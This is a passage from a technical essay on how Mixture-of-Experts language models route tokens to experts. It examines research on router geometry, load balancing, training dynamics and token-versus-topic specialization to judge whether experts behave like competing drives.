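Here Π<sub>r</sub> keeps the r directions in which the hidden states of actual text vary most, and I − Π<sub>r</sub> keeps the rest. If hidden states vary little outside these r directions, the last term is negligible, and two tokens that are close along them must receive similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared pairs of tokens from 16 web texts in the middle layer of five models and found this pattern in all five models. The converse did not hold, because tokens with very different hidden states sometimes had similar scores too.

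They conclude that similar hidden states must activate similar experts, which is slightly more than the proposition establishes. In the three-expert example, h = (1.41, 1.39) gives the scores 1.41, 1.39 and 1.82 and selects experts 1 and 3, but the almost identical h = (1.39, 1.41) selects experts 2 and 3. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) give the missing condition in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*. The selection cannot change as long as every score moves by less than half the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest rejected one. At h = (2, 1) that gap is 0.8, so the selection stays the same if each score changes by less than 0.4. A sudden change of experts is weak evidence of a change of priorities, because a tiny change in the hidden state can switch the experts when those two scores are nearly equal.

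Most of the hidden state also has no effect on which experts the router selects. Labzin and colleagues show that a router with E experts can respond to at most E − 1 independent directions in the hidden state, because raising every score by the same amount changes neither the ranking nor the softmax weights. In a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts and a hidden state of 2,048 entries, at least 1,921 dimensions therefore don't affect the selection. A model could use directions that don't affect a given layer's router to represent that honesty matters more than tact. The experts that run could still respond to this priority, because they read the whole hidden state.

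### The decision may lie upstream

A defender of the drive reading can reply that the router doesn't need to make forecasts itself. By the thirtieth layer, attention and 29 earlier feed-forward blocks have updated the hidden state, which might already represent what the model is trying to do, or a conflict between two aims. Suppose the first entry of h in the three-expert example reflects how useful an answer would be, and the second reflects how harmful it would be. The state (2, 1) selects experts 1 and 3, while (1, 2) produces scores of 1, 2 and 2.1 and selects experts 2 and 3. Routing would then depend on the balance between usefulness and harm.

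Similar information does reach routers. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 330 mathematics problems and divided its written reasoning into 78,955 short segments. GPT-5.5 labeled each segment as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. The researchers then trained linear probes, which are classifiers that compute a weighted sum of their inputs, to predict a segment's label from one token's 128 router scores in one layer.

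A probe on the best layer's router scores reached 0.608 on a measure of accuracy that weights the six labels equally and has a maximum of 1. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 0.096. A probe on the full hidden state reached 0.658, and combining the router scores of nine layers did as well. The probes detected more than telltale words, because when the researchers classified whole segments, router scores (0.709) did better than the words themselves (0.566) or the model's initial vectors for them (0.624).

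A router's scores can reflect whether the model is planning or checking its work, but these are stages in solving one problem, not rival goals. Each score is a fixed weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so the scores contain no information that the hidden state lacks. If a probe could detect a conflict between helpfulness and caution in the scores, another probe could detect it in the hidden state.

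Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, tested how much a learned router contributes. They trained small language models with eight experts per layer, two of which ran for each token. One version had no router matrix and used the last eight of the hidden state's 768 entries directly as the scores. Another used a random matrix frozen throughout training, and a third picked experts at random every time.

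| Routing method | Commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag), percent correct | Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned router | 38.5 | 26.7 |
| Last eight entries of the hidden state | 39.0 | 27.4 |
| Frozen random matrix | 38.9 | 27.0 |
| New random choice each time | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| Dense model | 33.3 | 33.6 |

The choice of experts has to depend on the token, but the rest of the network can learn nearly all of that dependence. When the router was a frozen random matrix, the earlier layers learned to produce hidden states that it sorted usefully. The models were small and were trained with the altered routers from the start, so the result doesn't mean that anyone could replace the routers in a finished model. It does suggest that a model's judgment doesn't have to reside in a learned router.

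The reply therefore keeps arbitration possible by placing it outside the router. A dense model also has attention, earlier layers and a hidden state, and could weigh two aims there just as well. For the experts to have a role in arbitration, they would have to compete across layers. This is at least mechanically possible, because the outputs of the experts in layer 10 become part of the input to the router in layer 11. Labzin and colleagues found that the part of the hidden state that matters to one router partly predicts the part that matters to the next. After they aligned the layers' coordinates, a single linear rule for all layers explained between 39 and 71 percent of the variation in four models. This is evidence of continuity between layers. Showing competition would also require evidence that earlier experts push the output toward different results and that later routing depends on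 which result has priority.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that hidden states in late layers may reflect the output the model is about to produce more than the text it has just read. If they are right, routers in those layers may receive a kind of forecast. But it would be a single forecast for the whole model, and choosing among drives would require comparing what each drive would bring about.

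### How many selections one answer involves

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 48 layers and eight active experts per layer for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A 500-token reply therefore involves 24,000 routing steps and 192,000 expert selections, not counting the user's prompt.

None of these selections is final, because any later layer can amplify or cancel what an expert adds. A few selections might matter far more than the others, but the routing weights alone cannot identify them. An expert with a large weight may still output a vector close to zero, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) note in *The Expert Strikes Back*. The computation produces a single result only when the program draws the next token, and no router takes part in that draw. That token can then influence all later tokens through attention.

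Still, the 24,000 routing steps are related. In the experiment by Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, a probe that averaged one layer's router scores over a whole segment identified the segment's function with an accuracy of 0.708 on the same measure. For segments of at least six tokens, the probe was nearly as accurate without the first five tokens (0.677, compared with 0.693 for the full segment), so the signal doesn't come only from an opening "Wait" or "Let me". Something that lasts longer than one token influences the routing, as the course test requires of any system that chooses again at every step. But this lasting influence is a feature of the hidden states, and it can persist without any expert remaining in control.

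### Averaging predictions and multiplying them

The drive reading also depends on what happens to the outputs of the selected experts. The 1991 mixtures averaged the experts' predictions, weighted by the gating network. A modern layer adds the experts' output vectors instead, which affects the model's choice of words differently.

After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If two experts in the last layer each contribute to the logits, their contributions add. Since e<sup>a+b</sup> = e<sup>a</sup> × e<sup>b</sup>, adding logits multiplies probabilities, apart from a final division that makes them sum to 1.

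In this example, the next token commits the model to one of three replies, and two experts would assign them the probabilities below. Averaging gives each expert half the weight. Multiplying with equal weights means taking the square root of each product, then dividing the results by their sum.

| | Comply | Ask a question | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Expert B | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
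| Average | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| Multiplied | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Averaging the experts' probabilities makes the model comply or refuse in 81 percent of cases, as if a coin toss had put one expert in charge. Multiplying them favors replies that neither expert rules out, so the compromise becomes the most probable reply although neither expert ranks it first. With the weights 0.55 and 0.45 from the earlier example, the probabilities are (0.30, 0.51, 0.19), and the compromise still leads. An expert needs a weight above about 0.67 before its own favorite becomes the most probable reply. If adding vectors settled conflicts between experts, it would often do so by favoring a compromise, and neither expert would have won.

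This comparison applies only to the last layer, though, because earlier contributions pass through more attention and experts, which can transform them in ways that a simple product doesn't describe. Even in the last layer, it requires holding the final rescaling fixed. The rescaling depends on the whole residual stream, so a change to one expert's output slightly alters the effect of all the others. Herbst and colleagues handle this with a linear approximation, and describe the resulting contributions to the logits as approximately additive.

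The most important limit is that an expert outputs a vector, not a probability distribution. The vector adjusts what the rest of the model has already produced. If the adjustment raises one token's logit by 1 and changes no others, a token with a probability of 10 percent rises to about 23 percent, while one with a probability of 0.01 percent rises to about 0.03 percent. The same output can therefore make a refusal likely in one context and leave it very unlikely in another. Running a softmax on the vector alone would convert it into a distribution, but the model never does this, and the result would not be the expert's prediction.

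### Subagents as probability distributions

A theory of subagents uses the same mathematics. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The more probable an outcome is under an agent's distribution P<sub>i</sub>, the more the agent favors it, and its utility from an outcome o is log P<sub>i</sub>(o). The agents combine by logarithmic pooling:

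P(o) = (1/Z) · P<sub>1</sub>(o)<sup>β<sub>1</sub></sup> · P<sub>2</sub>(o)<sup>β<sub>2</sub></sup> · …

The weights β<sub>i</sub> sum to 1, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With two agents and equal weights, this is the multiplication in the table above. Lee and colleagues point out that any way of splitting a model's logits into a sum corresponds to such a pool, so the experts in the last layer seem to be natural candidates for subagents.

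Lee and colleagues count an agent as benefiting from the pool if its expected utility is at least as high under the combined distribution as under its own. Experts A and B would not benefit, since each has an expected utility of −0.54 under its own distribution, −2.03 under the multiplied one and −2.27 under the average. Two agents with the distributions (0.700, 0.299, 0.001) and (0.700, 0.001, 0.299) would both benefit, because they share a first choice and each nearly rules out the other's second choice. Their pool gives the first outcome a 95 percent probability, and each agent's expected utility rises from −0.62 to −0.53. Lee and colleagues prove that such mutual gains are possible only with three or more outcomes and never under averaging, which they compare to picking a dictator at random.

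This theory describes precisely how parts with different preferences could form a coherent whole, but it assumes that the parts have preferences. It gives each subagent a complete probability distribution over outcomes and treats what the subagent predicts as what it wants. An expert does not provide such a distribution, and nothing about it justifies interpreting its output as a preference. For example, an expert that helps to close brackets raises the probability of a bracket, and calling this a preference for brackets adds no information.

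The formula also cannot identify the subagents inside a given model. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into any number of distinct subagents. For example, agents with the distributions (0.10, 0.60, 0.30) and (0.48, 0.36, 0.16), both much less extreme than A and B, also produce the multiplied result in the table to within a tenth of a percentage point. The output of a dense model, which has no experts, can be split in the same way. The researchers caution that their results need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained network.

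The theory also describes only one time step, at which the outcomes are the possible next tokens. It therefore cannot show whether a subagent would keep steering toward the same result as the situation changed, which the outcome test requires.

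## How training divides the work among experts

The experts in an MoE layer start with random weights and no assigned subjects, and only training makes them different from one another. "Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts", the paper that introduced the method, described this process as a competition. The competition would lend support to the drive reading if what an expert wins could give it something like an interest of its own.

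### What the first experts competed for

Suppose the correct answer to a training case is 10, expert A outputs 4, expert B outputs 12, and the gate gives each half the weight, so their blend is 8. If the error measure uses only the blend, training pushes both outputs up, including B's, which is already too high. Jacobs and colleagues noted that experts trained this way learn to cancel the error that the others leave. The experts work well together, but many of them end up contributing to every case. The 1991 rule instead compares each expert's output with the correct answer, so training moves B down toward 10 whatever A outputs.

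The rule treats the gate's weight on expert i as a prior probability p<sub>i</sub>, a guess made before anyone has seen the answer. Once the answer is known, Bayes' theorem gives the expert's responsibility for it:

q<sub>i</sub> = p<sub>i</sub>e<sup>−d<sub>i</sub>²/2</sup> / (p<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−d<sub>1</sub>²/2</sup> + p<sub>2</sub>e<sup>−d<sub>2</sub>²/2</sup> + …)

Here d<sub>i</sub> is the distance between the expert's output and the correct answer. The denominator measures how probable the whole mixture made that answer, and training raises its logarithm. The gate computes its priors with a softmax over scores s<sub>i</sub>, so raising one score raises that expert's prior and lowers all the others. Jacobs and Jordan worked out the net effect on the logarithm, which is simply

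q<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>

The gate therefore moves each expert's prior toward its responsibility. With two experts, equal priors and squared errors of 1 and 4, the terms in the denominator are 0.5 × 0.607 and 0.5 × 0.135, and the responsibilities are 0.82 and 0.18. The better expert's score rises in proportion to 0.32, and the other's falls by the same amount. If the scores move by exactly 0.32, the priors become 0.65 and 0.35. The same errors then give responsibilities of 0.89 and 0.11, although neither expert has improved, so an early lead tends to grow.

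Training also moves each expert's output toward the answer in proportion to its responsibility times its error. This gives 0.82 × 1 = 0.82 for the better expert and 0.18 × 2 = 0.36 for the worse one. A simpler rule that weighted the errors by the priors alone would give 0.5 and 1, so the worse expert would learn faster.

In the 1991 vowel experiment, all the experts first moved toward the same compromise, the best single line for all four vowels. Then some happened to receive more error from one pair of vowels, and their paths diverged. In every simulation with four or eight experts, all but two or three experts ended with a weight of practically zero. Nowlan and Hinton saw the same in their larger vowel tests, where the final mixture often used fewer than half of the original parameters.

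An expert therefore gains more influence on a kind of case and more training on it. Jacobs and Jordan also trained six experts to drive a simulated robot arm along a set path while it carried various loads. The gating network received only a label for each load, not its mass, yet the experts came to specialize in categories such as light, medium and heavy loads. They became different controllers for the same task of keeping the arm on its path.

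### One loss for the whole network

Modern MoE layers have gone back to blending their experts' outputs. Training provides no correct output for an expert in layer 20, because the training text specifies only the next token. The model is scored on the probability it gave that token, and the error signal travels backward from that score through all the later layers to reach the expert.

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, write out what this signal does to the router. If C is the loss on one token, s<sub>j</sub> the score of a selected expert, w<sub>j</sub> its routing weight, E<sub>j</sub> its output and y the layer's blended output, then

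∂C/∂s<sub>j</sub> = w<sub>j</sub> ∇C · (E<sub>j</sub> − y)

The vector ∇C points in the direction of change in the layer's output that would increase the loss fastest. Training moves scores the opposite way, so an expert's weight rises if its output differs from the blend in a direction that lowers the loss.

In the earlier three-expert example, experts 1 and 3 output (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6), and the blend was (0.13, 0.16). Suppose a larger first entry would lower the loss, so that ∇C = (−1, 0). Expert 1 exceeds the blend by 0.27 in that entry, so the derivative for its score is 0.55 × (−0.27) = −0.15. Expert 3 falls short by 0.33, so the derivative for its score is 0.45 × 0.33 = 0.15. Training raises expert 1's score and lowers expert 3's by the same amount. Expert 2's score doesn't change because it did not run.

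Each selected expert receives the same error signal, ∇C, scaled by its routing weight. It therefore learns to supply what the sum of the others' outputs still lacks, which is the cooperation that Jacobs and colleagues had wanted to avoid. Selecting only a few experts now prevents interference from the rest. Experts still compete for routing weight, but that weight is adjusted to improve the whole network's prediction. The experts are trained together, with auxiliary terms that mainly regulate how evenly the work is spread among them.

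### Could competition for tokens breed self-preserving experts?

A shared objective does not guarantee that every part of a system serves it. An animal's genes mostly succeed or fail together, yet some spread by getting into more than their fair share of eggs or sperm, even when this harms the animal. Experts compete for tokens, and an expert that receives more gets more training. Perhaps training favors experts that are good at attracting tokens, as evolution favors genes that are good at getting copied.

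The analogy fails because standard training doesn't copy busy experts or delete idle ones. Extra tokens only change an expert's weights, in whatever direction lowers the shared loss. If an adjustment would bring an expert more tokens but make the model's predictions worse, training moves the weights the other way.

An expert also has little opportunity to attract tokens. Its router's input comes entirely from earlier layers, and in pre-training the next token comes from the training text rather than from the model, so nothing an expert outputs can affect whether the router selects it elsewhere in the passage. When a model generates its own text, as in some forms of post-training, an expert could make certain words more likely, and those words could produce hidden states that lead the router to select the same expert again. But the reward still depends on the answer as a whole, so training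 would strengthen this loop only if it coincided with better answers.

Only the objection's point about entrenchment holds. An expert that didn't run gets no credit for what it might have contributed, so a mediocre expert can keep tokens that another would have handled better. This makes the mediocre expert's position stable but doesn't give it any tendency to defend that position. To pass the outcome test, it would have to change its behavior to win back tokens it had lost, and neither learning rule rewards this.

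This argument comes from the learning rules, not from an experiment. It does not rule out that a network trained on one objective might develop an aim its designers did not intend, but competition for tokens gives no particular reason to expect such an aim to be confined to a single expert.

### When two specialists beat a compromise

If all experts serve the same loss, one might wonder why they specialize at all. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, give a simple illustration with two experts that estimate the same quantity. Each is accurate on one half of the possible inputs, with an error of ε there, and inaccurate on the other half, with an error of δ. (An error here is the square root of the total squared error over that half.) A router that always picks the right specialist has a total squared error of 2ε². Any fixed weighted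 average of the two has a total squared error of at least

((δ − ε)/2)²

whenever δ is larger than ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the router achieves 0.02, while no fixed compromise can do better than 0.16. A weight that suits one half of the inputs is wrong for the other.

The guarantee holds only if δ is more than about 3.8 times ε. When the experts are less specialized, averaging them can do better. For example, if δ is 0.2 and the two experts always err in opposite directions, weighting them equally gives a total of 0.005, because the errors partly cancel. The result also assumes that the router already has the correct boundary. The paper analyzes separately how hard that boundary is to learn.

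The tension in this example is between two kinds of input, and both experts have the same target throughout. In another of their results, each expert outputs a single constant number, whatever the input. A fixed average of these outputs would also be constant, but with enough experts and weights that depend on the input, the mixture can approximate any continuous function whose values lie within the range of those constants, even if only a few experts run at a time. Switching among experts can therefore be complicated and appear well judged even when the experts themselves are simple.

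### Load balancing

In the early vowel mixtures it did little harm that most experts fell out of use. In a large language model it would waste most of the memory, so developers add a pressure toward equal use. Yoon and colleagues give the formula for a widely used version, which the Switch Transformer introduced:

R = λN(f<sub>1</sub>p̄<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>p̄<sub>2</sub> + …)

Training adds R = λN Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>p̄<sub>i</sub> to the prediction loss, where N is the number of experts, f<sub>i</sub> is the share of selections in a batch of text that went to expert i, p̄<sub>i</sub> is the average probability that the router gave that expert, and λ sets how much the term counts. If four experts are used equally and the router's average probabilities match their shares, the sum multiplied by N is 4 × 4 × 0.25² = 1. If one expert takes 70 percent of selections and the others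 take 10 percent each, again with matching probabilities, it rises to 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08.

For each token, the load-balancing term lowers the scores of experts whose load is above average and raises the others, where the average is weighted by the router's probabilities for that token. The calculation doesn't use the experts' outputs or the loss that other experts would have produced. DeepSeek-V3 instead adds a small correction to each expert's score and adjusts it based only on how busy the expert has been.

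Load balancing reduces an overloaded expert's influence based on how many tokens it has processed, regardless of the results. A satisfied drive also loses influence, but because its goal has been met, as when hunger weakens after an animal eats. Load balancing also operates during training. Once the model is in use, an expert that has just handled a thousand tokens in a row is no less likely to get the next one.

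Balancing has a less obvious consequence, which Wang and colleagues derive as Proposition 2 of *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They describe each token's hidden state as h<sub>i</sub> = μ + ξ<sub>i</sub>, where μ is a component that all the tokens share and the ξ<sub>i</sub> are individual differences that average out to zero. The router P turns μ into a list of scores, Pμ, that it adds for every token. If that list favors expert 1, every token leans toward expert 1 and the load becomes uneven. For small scores, softmax is almost linear, so the individual differences cancel in the average and a simplified balancing loss is approximately

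‖Pμ − m‖² / E²

where E is the number of experts and m is a list that repeats the average entry of Pμ. The loss is close to zero only if μ adds nearly the same amount to every expert's score, in which case it has no effect on the selection. Balancing teaches the router to ignore what all tokens have in common.

In practice, balancing is only one part of the training objective, so Wang and colleagues expect routers to suppress the shared direction only partly. They found this in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Its hidden states become more alike in the deeper layers, but the router's outputs do not to the same degree. Two models trained without a balancing loss, Trinity Mini and Moonlight, showed no such suppression. These two also used a different optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the balancing loss.

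The proposition matters for the drive reading because a model's most general values may well be common to all tokens. If a constant preference for honesty took the form of a fixed direction in every hidden state, balancing would push routers to give it little weight when selecting experts, though it could still affect what the selected experts do.

Which features count as shared depends on the batch. If a batch contains only legal documents, all its tokens share legal language, and balancing spreads them over all the experts. According to Wang and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues found in 2025 that balancing over small batches removes topic specialization, so that inputs on different topics use the same experts in the same proportions, while balancing over large and varied batches avoids this. Wang and colleagues offer their proposition as a possible explanation. If it is correct, whether a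 model has anything resembling a "law expert" depends partly on how its engineers group documents when they compute an auxiliary loss. Balancing could also prevent experts from specializing in a lasting feature of one conversation, such as the user's apparent intent, because all the tokens in that conversation share it.

### Dividing the work without competition

Experts can also specialize without competing. In 2021, Roller and colleagues replaced the learned router with a fixed hash function that assigned each token to an expert by token ID. This method needed no balancing loss, and their models matched or outperformed models with the learned routers of the time. The result suggested that experts can adapt to almost any consistent division of the work.

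Later work partly supports this. Mohamud and colleagues found that a frozen random router performed comparably to a learned one, while choosing experts at random each time did not, so consistency seems to matter more than which expert gets which tokens. Learned routers are still the standard, however, and even DeepSeek's latest models use hashing only in their first few layers.

### Whether routers pick the best experts

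A router learns only from the experts it selects, so it may not learn to select others that would have done better. Yoon and colleagues tested how often this happens, using correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to difficult mathematics problems. At each token, they replaced the eight experts selected in one layer with each of 32 alternative sets. They drew each set of eight at random from the 32 highest-scoring experts, with a preference for higher scores. They left everything else unchanged and measured the probability that the model gave to the next token of the solution.

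Yoon and colleagues call a token confident if this probability averaged more than 90 percent over the alternative sets, and fragile if it averaged 50 percent or less. Tokens in between are ambiguous. In the last layer they found:

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's choice was the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
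| Probability with the best choice | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

The good result on confident tokens means little, because almost any choice works there. On fragile tokens, the router's choice ranked first among 33 sets less often than the 3 percent expected by chance, though it ranked in the top ten 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 30.3 percent by chance. The last layers of three other models had the same problem, and the best alternative raised the probability on fragile tokens by 12 to 25 percentage points.

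These gaps probably exaggerate how much a better router could gain. The researchers picked the best of 33 sets after seeing the correct token, and some set will look good in hindsight even if nothing in the hidden state could have identified it. They also acknowledge that the token in the successful solution may have been a lucky draw.

To test whether a router could learn to choose better, they retrained only the last layer's router on about 2,000 correct solutions. This slightly raised the success rate on competition mathematics for both models they tried, which they take only as proof that some improvement is possible. On fragile tokens in the original solutions, the retrained router made the best choice more often (1.9 percent of the time instead of 0.6), but the average probability of the correct token fell from 37.5 to 35.0 percent. Part of that drop may come from a change in which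 tokens counted as fragile.

Arbitration would be most useful at fragile tokens, where the model's next step is in doubt and the choice of experts makes a difference. On a drive reading, selection should be especially careful there, but the router seems to do little better than a random draw from its own shortlist. This undermines the inference that an expert was right for the situation because the router chose it. It doesn't refute the drive reading, since an arbitrator can choose badly, and the experiment measured success at mathematics, not the priority of one aim over another.

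### What later training changes

People usually associate a model's values with post-training, so if experts were drives such as helpfulness and caution, one might expect post-training to reorganize them. Zhou and colleagues compared checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) of several models. They examined individual neurons inside the experts. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the expert's output, and its importance is the typical size of that addition for a given kind of text, including the effect of the routing weight.

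Zhou and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer by importance and compared the rankings at successive checkpoints using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. During pre-training, the median correlation was 0.939 for OLMoE and 0.842 for OpenMoE. Rankings of whole experts were more stable, at 0.990 and 0.916. In most of the OLMoE intervals selected for this comparison, the neuron ranking changed noticeably while no more than 5 percent of the routing load moved between experts. What the experts do can therefore change considerably while routing stays stable. Changes in the neuron rankings accumulated, and the correlation between the first and last pre-training checkpoints was only 0.337 for OLMoE and 0.450 for OpenMoE.

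In post-training, the ranking changed most during the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers. Across that stage the correlation was 0.972 for OLMoE and 0.853 for Instella, another open model. Instella's change was about as large as the change between two of OpenMoE's pre-training checkpoints. The later stages, including training on people's preferences between answers, left the ranking almost untouched. The median correlation across all the stages was between 0.997 and 0.998 for both models, which taken alone would suggest that post-training adds assistant behavior by making small adjustments to an organization that pre-training has already established. Checkpoints are much further apart in some stages than in others, so the figures don't measure how fast a model changes.

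The most plausible reading is that supervised fine-tuning does most of the reorganizing that assistant behavior requires, and later stages adjust how the model uses the result. The later stages could still add values. In a layer with 10,000 neurons, five could move from the bottom of the ranking to the top and the correlation would still be 0.997. If those five determined whether the model refuses a dangerous request, its response to such requests could change completely.

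The measure would also miss a reversal in a neuron's effect, because importance depends on the size of the neuron's contribution. A neuron that used to make refusals more likely and now makes them less likely could keep the same rank. The measure detects changes to attention only through their effects on the experts. The study's groups of text cover chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, but none is devoted to requests that a model should refuse, so neurons that matter mainly for those requests could change a great deal without affecting the ranking much.

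## Which text reaches which expert

To find out what experts specialize in, researchers usually run a model on text from known sources and count which tokens the router sends to each expert. These counts show which tokens an expert receives, but not what it does with them. They are still relevant to whether routing arbitrates among goals, because a router that did this would have to respond to something besides the current word and the subject of the text. The counts give a rough idea of how much of the routing those two factors explain.

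### Words before topics

Early evidence suggested that routing depends on individual words. In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a family of open models. The larger ones have 32 experts per MoE layer and run two for each token. They fed in books, web pages, scientific papers and code, and found that tokens from every source spread over the experts in nearly the same proportions, though one expert received slightly more code and another slightly more text from books. Tokens from four programming languages were also spread similarly. Human languages differed more clearly. In a set of talks translated into 12 languages, Japanese and Korean tokens both went disproportionately to expert 14, and tokens from simplified and traditional Chinese to experts 5 and 16.

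Token identity mattered far more. The router sent the fragment "ed" to the same few experts whether it came from "preferred" or "led", and it was similarly consistent with "an" in "an apple" and "another". The most frequent tokens of one expert included "can", "will" and "would", and those of another included "have", "has" and "had". Xue and colleagues called this context-independent specialization, and it explains most of the exceptions. Expert 21, which received much of the code and mathematics, also received many equals signs and line breaks, which are common in both. Languages also differ in the tokens they use. The router can therefore appear to sort text by topic when it is sorting individual tokens.

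Routing also settled early. In OpenMoE, the assignment of tokens hardly changed between checkpoints, even after the team cut the share of code in the training data and changed the training objective. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) measured the same tendency in OLMoE, which runs eight of the 64 experts in each layer for each token. After 1 percent of pre-training, up to about 60 percent of the experts selected for a given text already matched the finished model's selections, compared with 12.5 percent by chance.

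In OpenMoE, token order could override the router's choice, because each expert had a fixed capacity and later tokens went without it once it was full. This affected few tokens in ordinary pre-training text but a large share in instruction-following conversations, where the mix of tokens was different. These tokens missed the expert because it was full, not because a more important goal took priority. Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE have no such limit.

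### Parts of speech

OpenMoE often sent words of the same grammatical kind to the same expert, so routers might respond to syntax as well as to particular words. Mixtral's developers had seen hints of this in their model. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) tested it in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, using six models and 5,000 English sentences, or about 116,000 tokens. For each part of speech, they ranked the experts in every layer by how many of its tokens they received. They then calculated the share of selections that went to the top k experts, where k is the number of experts the model runs per token.

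| Model | Experts run per token | Share going to the top experts | Share if spread evenly | Part of speech guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 86% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 80% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 82% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 75% |

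In OLMoE, for instance, the eight experts chosen most often for a given part of speech received almost half of its selections on average, about four times what an even split would give them. But an expert chosen often for every kind of token would also raise this score. Antoine and colleagues also compared each expert's mix of parts of speech with the mix in the whole corpus. The two differed in all six models, though the researchers concede that the size of these differences is hard to interpret.

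The last column comes from a small network trained to guess a token's part of speech only from the list of experts the token had passed through. It was right for 75 to 89 percent of tokens. This doesn't prove that routers track grammar, because always guessing a word's most common part of speech is right 91 percent of the time. A router that recognized only individual words, and always sent "the" to one set of experts and "house" to another, would make the network's task just as easy. Testing which explanation is right would require comparing the experts chosen for a word such as "run" when it is a noun and when it is a verb. In three of the models, removing the early layers' selections reduced the network's accuracy more than removing the late layers' selections, so the early layers of those models seem to carry more of the information about part of speech.

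### Topics in OLMoE, but hardly in Mixtral

Muennighoff and colleagues found clear differences between topics. For each expert, they calculated the share of tokens from a given source that were routed to it. Each token goes to eight of the 64 experts in a layer, so every expert would receive 12.5 percent of the tokens if the source made no difference and the load was even. One expert in the first layer received nearly 100 percent of the tokens from scientific papers, and many others were well above or below 12.5 percent on specialized sources. The load was much more even on general web pages. In Mixtral 8x7B, where each token goes to two of eight experts, the experts stayed close to the equivalent rate of 25 percent for every source.

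Vocabulary explains some of this too. In layer 7 of OLMoE, one expert received most occurrences of "brother", "daughter" and "husband", and was also among the three most used on books. Another received units such as "GHz" and was heavily used on both scientific papers and code. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that specialization by vocabulary and by domain are related, because each domain has its own distribution of words. They also found that in later layers the routing depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the one it had just read. An expert in a late layer can therefore be as closely tied to the vocabulary of the output as one in an early layer is to the vocabulary of the input.

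Xue and colleagues also found Mixtral to be an exception, since it lacked the strong routing by token identity that they saw in DeepSeekMoE. Both teams suspect the cause is sparse upcycling, in which engineers take a trained dense model, copy its feed-forward block once for each expert, add a router and continue training. All the experts in a layer start out identical, and only differences in what they receive can make them diverge. As long as they remain similar, they process a legal text in much the same way, so training puts little pressure on the router to sort by subject.

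This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Xue and colleagues say only that Mixtral "probably" came from the dense model Mistral 7B, citing a post on X. Testing the explanation would require training two otherwise identical models, one from copies and one from scratch, and comparing their routing. Mixtral also has far fewer experts than OLMoE. It runs two of its eight experts for each token, so each handles a quarter of all tokens on average, which leaves less room for specialists. Its experts are still not interchangeable, since Antoine and colleagues found that they received different parts of speech. If the explanation is correct, it is a problem for the drive reading, because each layer of Mixtral would have started with eight copies of the same drive.

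### One word with two meanings

In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested whether a word's meaning, and not only its token identity, affects which experts it goes to. They tested six models from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families on 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. In some pairs the word has the same sense in both sentences, and in others it has different senses, as when someone carries camping gear and sound carries over water. Each prompt asked for a definition of the word in its context and ended with the word itself, so that the researchers could compare how the model routed that word.

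To compare models with different numbers of experts, they corrected the overlap for chance:

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

Here o is the number of experts the two cases share, k is the number run per token, and N is the number available. DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 of 256, so two random selections would share 64/256 = 0.25 experts on average. If two selections share six experts, the score is 5.75/7.75 = 0.74.

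In all six models, the overlap was higher when the word had the same sense, and the difference was statistically significant. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the sentence and changed one word, for example replacing "glorious" in a remark about a show with "splendid" or "notable". The overlap was again higher for the replacement that preserved the meaning. This helps rule out the possibility that the first result arose only because the same-sense pairs had more similar surrounding text.

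The effect is small, however. The average scores for same and different meanings were at most about 0.06 apart, which in DeepSeek-R1 amounts to less than half an expert out of eight. The gap was widest in the middle layers. It also tended to be wider in larger models, although six models from three families are weak evidence for a trend. The router could produce this result without looking up meanings, because by the middle layers the hidden state already reflects the surrounding words.

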